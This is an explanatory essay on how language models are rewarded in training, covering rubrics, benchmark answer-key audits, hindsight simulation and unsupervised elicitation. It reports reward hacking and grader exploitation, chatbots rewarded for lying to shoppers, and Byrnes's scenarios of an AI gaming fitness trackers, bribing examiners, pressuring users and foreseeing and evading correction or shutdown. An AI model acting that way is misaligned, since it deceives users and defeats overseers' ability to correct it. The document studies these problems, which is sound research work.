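Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them easy to exploit in long training runs. For general requests they had no alternative, so they trained the final model, R1, partly on reward model scores. They used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Where no reliable signal existed, the team still used human annotation to create example data.

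A model that does well on questions with answer keys can still be unreliable on other facts. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems but correctly answered 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers.

An all-or-nothing reward can also encourage guessing. Under the Tülu function, "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns one point on average. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists fewer refusals to answer and poorly calibrated confidence among the side effects of such training. If a developer wants a model to admit when it doesn't know, someone has to decide how many points to give that answer.

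Verifiable rewards remove the need for preference comparisons on questions with checkable answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) goes further and says they eliminate the subjectivity and data-collection cost of human feedback. But Guo and colleagues conclude that success depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and the first two usually take human work.

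### Rubrics for questions without a single answer

A program can't check the answers to most questions people ask a doctor or a lawyer by matching them to a known result, but an expert can write a rubric for them. For a question about ending a lease, a lawyer might require the answer to give the correct notice period and to say that notice must be in writing. A language model then usually checks whether an answer meets each criterion. Because the lawyer has supplied the facts, the model only has to recognise them in the answer.

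Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning. A reward based only on the final result would not penalise those steps if the result was right.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large medical example. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Each criterion has a score between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not contain, such as misleading advice. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

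The usual measure of the grader's agreement with physicians is macro-F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agree with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

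GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's own test. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 when measured against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 when measured against one another. The study then used GPT-4.1 for 41,180 verdicts because its coders had no clinical training and could not have graded so many by hand.

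Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is a modest standard if they often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 29,511 cases, most of them judged by two physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5%. Harsh or lenient individuals were not the main reason, since differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Stricter selection of graders probably helped OpenAI's summarisation project, but it would therefore do little to reduce disagreement here.

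Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations should help a little, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. The analysis is less informative about plain facts such as doses. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify the criteria, and the models put about 70% in a category for value judgements rather than facts or procedures.

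A grader's agreement with experts may also change with the model it grades. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, groups of 90 and 45 physicians applied rubrics to answers from 23 model runs. Agreement between the groups fell below a macro-F1 of 0.6 in about 5 to 7% of cases for the three models on which they agreed best, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If physicians find some models' answers harder to grade consistently, a grader's test results from before training may not hold for the trained model.

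More specific criteria seem to help graders agree with experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for judging health advice with a tree of small yes-or-no questions, and the grader's agreement with six clinical experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. The method's developers made this comparison themselves.

Graders can agree that an answer meets a criterion even when the criterion is medically wrong. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence. GAPS instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. An auditor can check the criteria against those guidelines, but someone still has to notice when a guideline is out of date.

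### A rubric with weights

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal at Scale AI. In the simplest version, a grader judges each criterion separately and the program calculates

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

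One of their rubrics concerns a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm.

Suppose answer A goes through the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B says only to give about 150 mEq over four hours, as a partial treatment, because of the risk of correcting too fast. With slightly simplified criteria, the invented answers score as follows:

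| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first treatment is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows that the full amount is 780 mEq | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the blood values indicate severe acidity | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
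| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 (51%) | 2.6 (49%) |

The answer with five times the recommended dose wins because the weights let several marks for showing the working count for more than the dose. Every criterion is reasonable, and the grader has made no mistake. The rubric also came with numerical weights, which the researchers did not use in training. Under those, A would win by 12 points to 9. An expert could prevent the answer with the excessive dose from winning by giving any answer with a dangerous dose a score of zero.

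Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. A good grader might then notice that the dose matters most. But a single score, like a rater's overall preference, doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

### Who has to write the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics for their main experiments from reference answers, with about 7.5 criteria per question. In a smaller experiment, they compared model-written rubrics with the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards based on each kind of rubric and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

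| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall impression | 23.9% |
| Grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The gap between the last two rows is too small to show that models write better rubrics than physicians, and a seemingly similar run elsewhere in the paper scored 37.2%. But physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should have favoured the model trained on physicians' criteria, and that model didn't score higher. A language model can apparently take over the work of turning a good answer into a checklist.

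It is harder to have a model supply the good answer. Without that answer, the model-written rubrics scored 3.9 points lower. Models also seemed poor at anticipating errors, since removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting the most common or serious mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. For example, a doctor who has seen colleagues give the full dose of bicarbonate would know to write that criterion.

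The same small model, GPT-4o mini, graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular preferences.

### What audits found

Specialists make mistakes in answer keys and tests too. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which developers use to compare finished models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model must repair a fault, and the repair must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing those with problems.

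OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what that review missed. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. Since OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, the rate for the full set could be much lower, but these 82 alone make up 16% of the set's 500 tasks.

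In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct repairs. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One task described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

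Starting with failures makes sense for finding tests that reject good work, but it can't show how many tests accept bad work. Models would usually have passed tasks with tests that accept bad work, so few of those tasks would have been among the 138.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The review, published in July 2026, used models' attempts and records of their failures to flag likely flaws, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks were broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, memorized the original fix or passed because the tests were too lenient.

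Mathematics and science benchmarks also contain errors. Epoch AI, a research institute, addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark in a June 2026 update. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult questions from specialists around the world. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly reproduced the finding and began a version that it updates regularly. In September 2026 it released a refined set of 1,000 questions.

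The way developers select hard questions probably makes these error rates worse. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a model will be marked wrong on almost any question with a wrong answer key. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so 21% of the questions kept are faulty. If models can answer 95% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to about half. Expert reviewers have to remove the extra errors, and two rounds of review for Humanity's Last Exam evidently left many in place.

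### A wrong key as a reward

These are all evaluation sets, where a wrong answer key distorts a score. A wrong key used in training can change the model, and how much harm it does depends on how often the model already gives the wrong answer.

DeepSeek's training method compares the 16 answers to each question with one another. The push that an answer receives is

push = (its score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

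A positive push makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the key is wrong, and every answer that doesn't match it is correct:

| Answers that match the wrong key | Push on each of these | Push on each correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | None | None |
| 1 of 16 | +3.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 of 16 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

If none of the model's answers matches the key, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. A misprint in the key that turns 780 into 708 will therefore usually just waste computing time. An error in the key is harmful when it is a plausible mistake that the model sometimes makes itself. If a single answer matches the key, training strongly reinforces it, and the model becomes more likely to give the same wrong answer the next time the question appears.

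As with raters' mistakes, consistent errors in answer keys do more harm than scattered ones. If an expert writes a hundred keys from an outdated dosing guideline, those keys all train the model to follow the same wrong rule.

A test that is too narrow rewards a model for guessing or remembering details that the user never mentioned. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required, which the model had recalled from a project's release notes. Training on such a task would reward memory over programming skill. A test that is too wide rewards work the user didn't request, and one that is too lenient rewards broken programs, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with easy tests.

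### Checking the training material itself

Training environments, the collections of tasks, tools and tests in which models practise, may have different error rates from benchmarks. Developers can train on easier problems than they use for benchmarks, and the answer keys to easier problems are less likely to be wrong. But outsiders can inspect a public benchmark, while a company's private training tasks get only the checks that the company pays for.

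Gunjal and colleagues published their training rubrics, and one example shows why rubrics need checking. A chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The language model copied the word into the rubric as an important criterion, so the grader would look for an explanation of how immulcifiers work. A chemist would probably have caught the error on reading the question, but reading 20,000 questions takes a long time.

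A developer can start with questions where most of a model's answers agree with each other but contradict the key. An expert should check those keys against a source. For code, an engineer can write several correct programs and several broken ones, then see whether the tests pass the correct ones and fail the broken ones. Experts should also check answers that score high, because checking only failures will miss keys and tests that reward errors.

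This is slow work. OpenAI says finding the faults in SWE-bench Verified took several extensive human labelling campaigns. The original review involved 5,097 assessments, and the later audit at least 828 more.

### Whether the total work falls

OpenAI doesn't report the cost of these reviews, so this is a rough estimate. If each of the 5,097 assessments took 50 minutes, the time CriticGPT's contractors needed to review a program, the original review took about 4,250 hours. At $111 an hour, that would cost about $470,000, or $940 for each of the 500 tasks that remained. This excludes the cost of writing the tasks, which volunteers and companies had already done for their own projects.

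If each task were used to score 26 answers, as DeepSeek's questions were, the review would cost about $37 per answer, compared with about $93 for having an engineer assess each answer by hand. Reusing the tasks in ten training runs would cut the $37 to less than $4, so the saving depends heavily on reuse.

Answer keys are easier to reuse than preference comparisons because the key to a mathematics problem remains correct whichever model answers it. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when they include answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers have to keep collecting new comparisons. He estimates that a smaller contract, with about six weeks of deliveries, costs around $500,000.

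An answer key stops being useful when the model learns to solve the problem. Once all 16 of its answers are correct, they get equal scores, and training on them no longer changes the model. Developers then need harder problems, which take more expertise to write and more time to check. Lambert says that, apart from preferences, human data work now focuses mainly on writing prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. People clearly spend less time per scored answer than before, but the total amount of expert work may not have fallen.

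Rubrics can also become less useful as the model learns to exploit the grader. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how often an expert would have to provide new assessments. A small model wrote short stories, and a grader of similar ability scored them using a rubric. When the stories stopped improving in the expert's view, the researchers collected new expert assessments and revised the rubric. The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1, so the experiment measured how many assessments were needed, not how well people make them.

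Four rounds of rubrics gave the small model up to 35% of the improvement it got when the expert scored everything, and required about 3,000 expert assessments, one fiftieth as many. Most of the benefit came by the end of the first revision. If a person spent ten minutes on each assessment, 3,000 would take 500 hours and cost about $55,000 at $111 an hour.

Retraining the grader on the expert's assessments worked better than rewriting its instructions. It achieved the full improvement with a third as many assessments as direct scoring needed, and with a tenth as many in a second experiment, on plans for AI safety research. The graders were much harder to exploit when they learned from the expert's written reasons as well as the scores. If the same holds for human experts, a developer who pays a doctor to assess an answer should also pay her to explain what is wrong with it.

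## Signals from outcomes and from the model's own knowledge, from 2025

Doctors who grade medical advice with a rubric and raters who compare two answers both have to judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Two lines of research try to rely less on these early judgments. One evaluates an answer by what happens, or would probably happen, to people who act on it. The other trains a model on claims that the model itself represents as true, with few or no human judgments.

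### Judging by results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) use the term "prejudgement" for rating a model's action before its results are known. They argue that this limits what a model can learn, because a rater who doesn't recognise a good strategy will mark it down. They propose grounded rewards instead, which measure what happened after the model acted. A health assistant might be rewarded when a user's resting heart rate falls, and a language tutor when a pupil does well in an exam. People can still supply such rewards if they report results instead of predicting them, for example by saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it rather than guessing from the recipe.

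Grounded rewards could correct errors that a panel of experts can't, because all its members share them. If every doctor believes in a treatment that doesn't work, their votes, gold labels and rubrics will all support it, but their patients' recovery may show that it doesn't work. Silver and Sutton similarly argue that a model trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

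Their most successful example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Checking a proof this way is quick and puts nobody at risk, which is rarely true of judging medical or financial advice by its results.

Many factual answers have no outcome that a developer could measure. If a model gives the wrong date for a treaty, the user's sleep, health and income will probably stay the same. To catch the error, the developer would have to look up the date, as raters already do. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, objects that they leave out learning from others through language, which is how most people learn such dates.

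### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Silver and Sutton would let users choose what to measure. If a user asks to get fitter, a separate network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user is. They think a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of automatic learning this way. They also expect that people could gradually correct many bad rewards, though they don't guarantee it.

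Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that such systems could become very capable but argues that this plan would not control them. An AI rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a pupil's Spanish results could bribe the examiner. Adjusting the combination of signals doesn't help if the AI can exploit every available combination, and it could also get good feedback by pressuring the user. Developers currently fix such faults by switching the system off and changing the reward, but Byrnes expects this to stop working once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it.

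His worst cases assume much more capable systems than today's, and he supports them with arguments, not experiments. A milder version of the problem already exists. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, although a like shows only that an answer pleased someone. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o after giving too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds that rewarding a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can cause severe misalignment. This can happen when the real goal is rarely achievable and a useful step towards it is always available. Suppose a tutoring program can get a pupil through one exam every 100 lessons, which earns it 10 points. The developer adds 0.2 points for each practice quiz, because quizzes help pupils learn. A program that only sets quizzes, one per lesson, then earns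 20 points per 100 lessons, but its pupils never take the exam.

People therefore need to check grounded rewards by hand too. For the fitness assistant, someone would have to examine a sample of users to see whether those with rising scores were actually fitter.

### Foresight and hindsight

Hindsight feedback is a judgement that someone gives after learning the real or simulated consequences of an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that simulates these consequences, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*). The difficulty here is that users have to predict what will happen and the model's answer influences their prediction, whereas in the theory described earlier, raters couldn't see everything that had already happened.

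Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. Leaving out the symbols for time and for the user's preferences, they are:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × U(s, z)

Both sums run over the possible states of the world *s*, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The user's state of mind after the conversation is *z*, which determines what she does next. *U(s, z)* is how well that works out for her if the state is *s*. The two values differ only in the probabilities. The foresight value uses *b(s | z)*, the probability the user assigns to *s* after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value uses *P(s | w)*, which comes from a separate world model *w*, a system that predicts outcomes without access to the conversation.

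Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase at the best price is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K, the customer becomes 90% sure and buys it:

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" | Buys it | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |
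| "None of them has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training a chatbot on foresight feedback, which depends on what the customer expects to happen, rewards lying because the chatbot can change those expectations by what it says. Hindsight feedback rewards telling the truth because it depends on the outcome a world model predicts, which the chatbot's claims can't change.

### The shopping experiment

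Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots that advised simulated customers about products, restaurants and online courses. For each task they collected 10,000 training comparisons, none of them made by people. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. It made this choice before the outcome for ordinary feedback and afterwards for hindsight feedback.

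At the end of the study, the researchers recruited 200 participants through Prolific, gave each a product requirement such as 8K resolution, and assigned half to each of two shopping chatbots. Participants chose what to ask, read replies that the researchers had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

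| Measure | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility uses the same scale as the television example, except that a suitable product earns less than 1 if a cheaper one would have met the need. The gap of 0.05 between the immediate ratings is much smaller than its standard error of about 0.14, so participants apparently couldn't tell which chatbot had served them better. Asking more people for the same rating wouldn't have helped, but the difference was obvious once participants knew the outcome.

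Hindsight feedback also helped when the simulator was poor. In a training run with Llama 2 7B, ordinary feedback lowered true utility to −0.71 on simulated customers, while hindsight feedback raised it to 0.18. When Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes itself, utility still reached 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that a simulator's mistakes don't give the chatbot an incentive to deceive, because the chatbot can't influence them.

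That argument covers deception but not honest error. If a simulator wrongly represents 20 mg of a medicine as safe for a 70-year-old, every simulated patient will do well on it, and the model will learn to recommend that dose. The shopping experiment didn't test for this problem, because the researchers had invented the product details and the chatbot could read them all. The experiment usefully shows that hindsight can make a model report facts it has, but it doesn't show that a simulator can supply missing facts.

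Some of the honesty carried over to other subjects. When a model was trained only on shopping conversations, hindsight feedback raised its average score on the hallucination questions of TrustLLM, a public test, from 0.44 to 0.50, while ordinary feedback lowered it to 0.43. On the question-answering part of another test, HaluEval, hindsight feedback barely raised the score (0.57 to 0.58), and its advantage came mostly from ordinary feedback lowering the score to 0.50.

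Before using simulated outcomes for medical advice, a developer would need a pharmacist to check a sample of them against the drugs' known effects. These checks are gold labels for the simulator and have to include cases it is likely to get wrong.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Liang and colleagues used simulation partly to avoid the practical and ethical problems of exposing people to real consequences. Forecasts of public events raise fewer of these problems, because nobody has to act on them. A model states the probability *p* that something will happen. Once the result is known, a program can calculate the Brier score, a standard measure for which lower is better:

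Brier score = (p − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. A model therefore does best by giving an honest estimate. The all-or-nothing rewards described earlier can instead encourage it to guess.

Developers can avoid waiting for new events by asking the model about things that happened after its training text ends, provided its search results don't reveal the answer. People still have to word each question so that the result will be clear, and then check what happened. Training a model to forecast elections may also do little to improve its accuracy about drug doses.

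With advice, the delay is harder to avoid. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the consequences beyond step N can change a comparison between two ways of acting:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose outcomes arrive monthly, γ is 0.9 and monthly rewards range from 0 to 1, so the total can't exceed 10. After one year, later consequences could still change the comparison by up to 2.5 points. That falls to 0.2 after three years, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Silver and Sutton see an advantage in such delays, which they think could slow AI systems that improve themselves.

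Real outcomes can also mislead because of confounding, which occurs when people who receive different advice already differ in other ways. Suppose a model sends 1,000 seriously ill people to hospital, where 5% die, though 10% would have died at home. It tells another 1,000 people with mild symptoms to rest, and 0.1% die. A reward for survival favours the advice to rest, even though going to hospital halved the death rate. DeepSeek's training method avoids this mistake by comparing 16 answers to the same question. A simulator allows the same comparison by replaying one patient 16 times, but a real patient can follow only one piece of advice.

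The usual remedy for confounding is to assign advice at random, but then some users get advice that may harm them. Suppose doubling a dose raises the risk of a serious side effect from 1% to 2%. A trial would need about 2,300 people on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and the higher dose would cause the side effect in about 23 people. A pharmacist could look up the correct dose in a table within minutes. Training on real outcomes makes most sense where no reference work has the answer and a mistake does little harm.

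### What a model represents as true

A model may represent a fact internally without stating it. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 robot experiments, described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People watching would then think the diamond is safe, while the system represents it as gone.

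Researchers want to train a reporter, a part of the system that tells people what the system represents. But a reporter that only predicts what viewers would believe gives the same answers as the intended one whenever the viewers are right. Human labels can't distinguish the two unless they cover some cases that fool viewers, labelled by someone with better information. Human labels had the same limitation in the case of the robot hand in front of the camera.

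In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to find such knowledge without labels. The probes that Goodfire later used as rewards learned from another model's verdicts, but this earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), used only pairs of opposite statements. If the probe gives one statement the probability p₁ and its opposite p₂, training minimises

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes the smaller one toward 0. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 give a total loss of 0.0025. Swapping them gives the same loss, so someone still has to find out which end of the scale means "true".

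A deeper problem is that properties other than truth can also hold for a statement but not for its opposite. A probe that detected what most people believe could satisfy the formula just as well. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods of this kind often fail to find knowledge for that reason.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to overcome this objection. Jiaxin Wen had also led the experiments on models that mislead raters, and Burns was one of the co-authors. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together to a pretrained model. In slightly simplified form, it scores a set as follows:

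score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − number of contradictions

The model estimates each label's probability after seeing all the other labelled items. If the labels follow a concept it has learned, such as correct arithmetic, it can predict each label from the rest. The weight α usually starts at 50. Contradictions are simple, such as when two different answers to the same question are both labelled true.

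The search runs as follows:

1. The program gives random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. It picks another item, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. It repairs contradictions by trying the permitted combinations of labels and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. Sometimes it also accepts a lower score, though less often as the search goes on, so that early mistakes don't trap it.

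The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels. They compared the results with training on existing labels and on labels from GPT-4o:

| Task | Existing labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
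| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The existing labels were gold labels except in the third row, where they came from one rater per item. The test labels in that row were the majority verdicts of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority verdict better than a model trained on single ratings did, which is a more modest result than judging better than people. On the blog posts, where the bloggers' own information supplied the answers, five human judges were right only about 60% of the time.

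The result on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, is the most relevant to factual accuracy. CCS reached at most 63.0%, even after the researchers used the answers to pick its best version. ICM's 90.9% suggests that a large pretrained model can often distinguish the truth from what people commonly say. However, the test had been public for years, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's training text included it. With a smaller Llama model, ICM did somewhat worse than gold labels.

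Wen and colleagues also built an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used its scores to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On average the two assistants scored about the same, but the first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on problems with clear right answers. The assistants' scores came from another reward model, built from Claude 4 Opus, so the experiment doesn't establish how factually accurate either assistant was.

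### Consistent but false

ICM can't find a preference that the model couldn't predict from what it already knows. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems where the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and it did no better than guessing. Cases where the model finds a consistent but wrong pattern are a bigger concern for developers.

Take four claims that form two contradictory pairs. Two say that lightning never strikes the same place twice and that people use only 10% of their brains. The other two deny this. With α at 50 and invented probabilities, three ways of labelling the claims score as follows:

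| Labels follow | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 90% | 0 | −21.1 |
| Popular belief | 95% | 0 | −10.3 |
| No pattern: every claim is "true" | 99% | 2 | −4.0 |

The last row has the highest score, which shows why the program repairs contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty. After the repairs, popular belief scores highest because it is as free of contradictions as the facts and, in this example, more predictable to the model. Llama's result on TruthfulQA shows that this doesn't always happen, but nothing in the score prevents it.

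Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of when such methods should work. They argue that the supervision comes from pretraining, so the method as a whole is only partly unsupervised. In their theory, the best set of answers maximises

accuracy on N labelled items − √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

L is the number of bits needed to describe the whole set of answers using the pretrained model's expectations, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 labels and δ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.11 for a set that takes 10 bits and 0.32 for one that takes 100. A surprising set of answers therefore needs better support from the labels.

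This helps if the model's expectations are close to the truth. Where its training text mostly repeats a misconception, the false answers may take fewer bits than the true ones, in which case the penalty favours them. Enough labelled items can outweigh that. Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when the method gives the same result with no labels.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the problem directly. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on ICM. They argue that the usual test sets are too easy in three ways, and built harder ones that lacked each advantage:

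- Truth is the most prominent pattern in the usual sets. In real data, a confident tone or a popular opinion may be more prominent.
- The training sets contain a balanced mix of labels. Real answers can be very uneven, with far more true claims than false ones.
- Every item has a definite answer, unlike the many ambiguous items that Seo and colleagues found in public test sets.

No method worked reliably on any of the three. The researchers also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, in which people label easy items and the model has to apply what it learns to hard ones. Combining this with unsupervised methods and combining the results of several models or runs each helped only partly.

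### Labels for checking

Wen and colleagues still expect people to write the principles a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended. A random sample of claims may not be enough to check this for factual accuracy. Suppose popular belief is right about 95% of the claims in a dataset. A model that always follows popular belief will be right on about 95 of 100 random claims, and its developer may take the other five for ordinary mistakes. The same model will get none right if the test includes only claims that popular belief is wrong about. Only people who know the subject and the common mistakes about it can confidently put together such a test.

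Ye and Benton show that checking can take up much of an expert's time even when the expert also helps with training. Without expert guidance, training with a weak grader achieved 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on research plans before further training made the results worse. For the stories, writing each candidate rubric took only 10 expert assessments, but choosing the best three of 20 candidates took another 800, and each check for signs that the model was exploiting the grader took 100 more. A language model supplied these assessments cheaply, but a developer who needs doctors or lawyers would have to pay for each assessment. Ye and Benton kept checking during training because they found the damage hard to reverse once the model had learned to exploit its grader.
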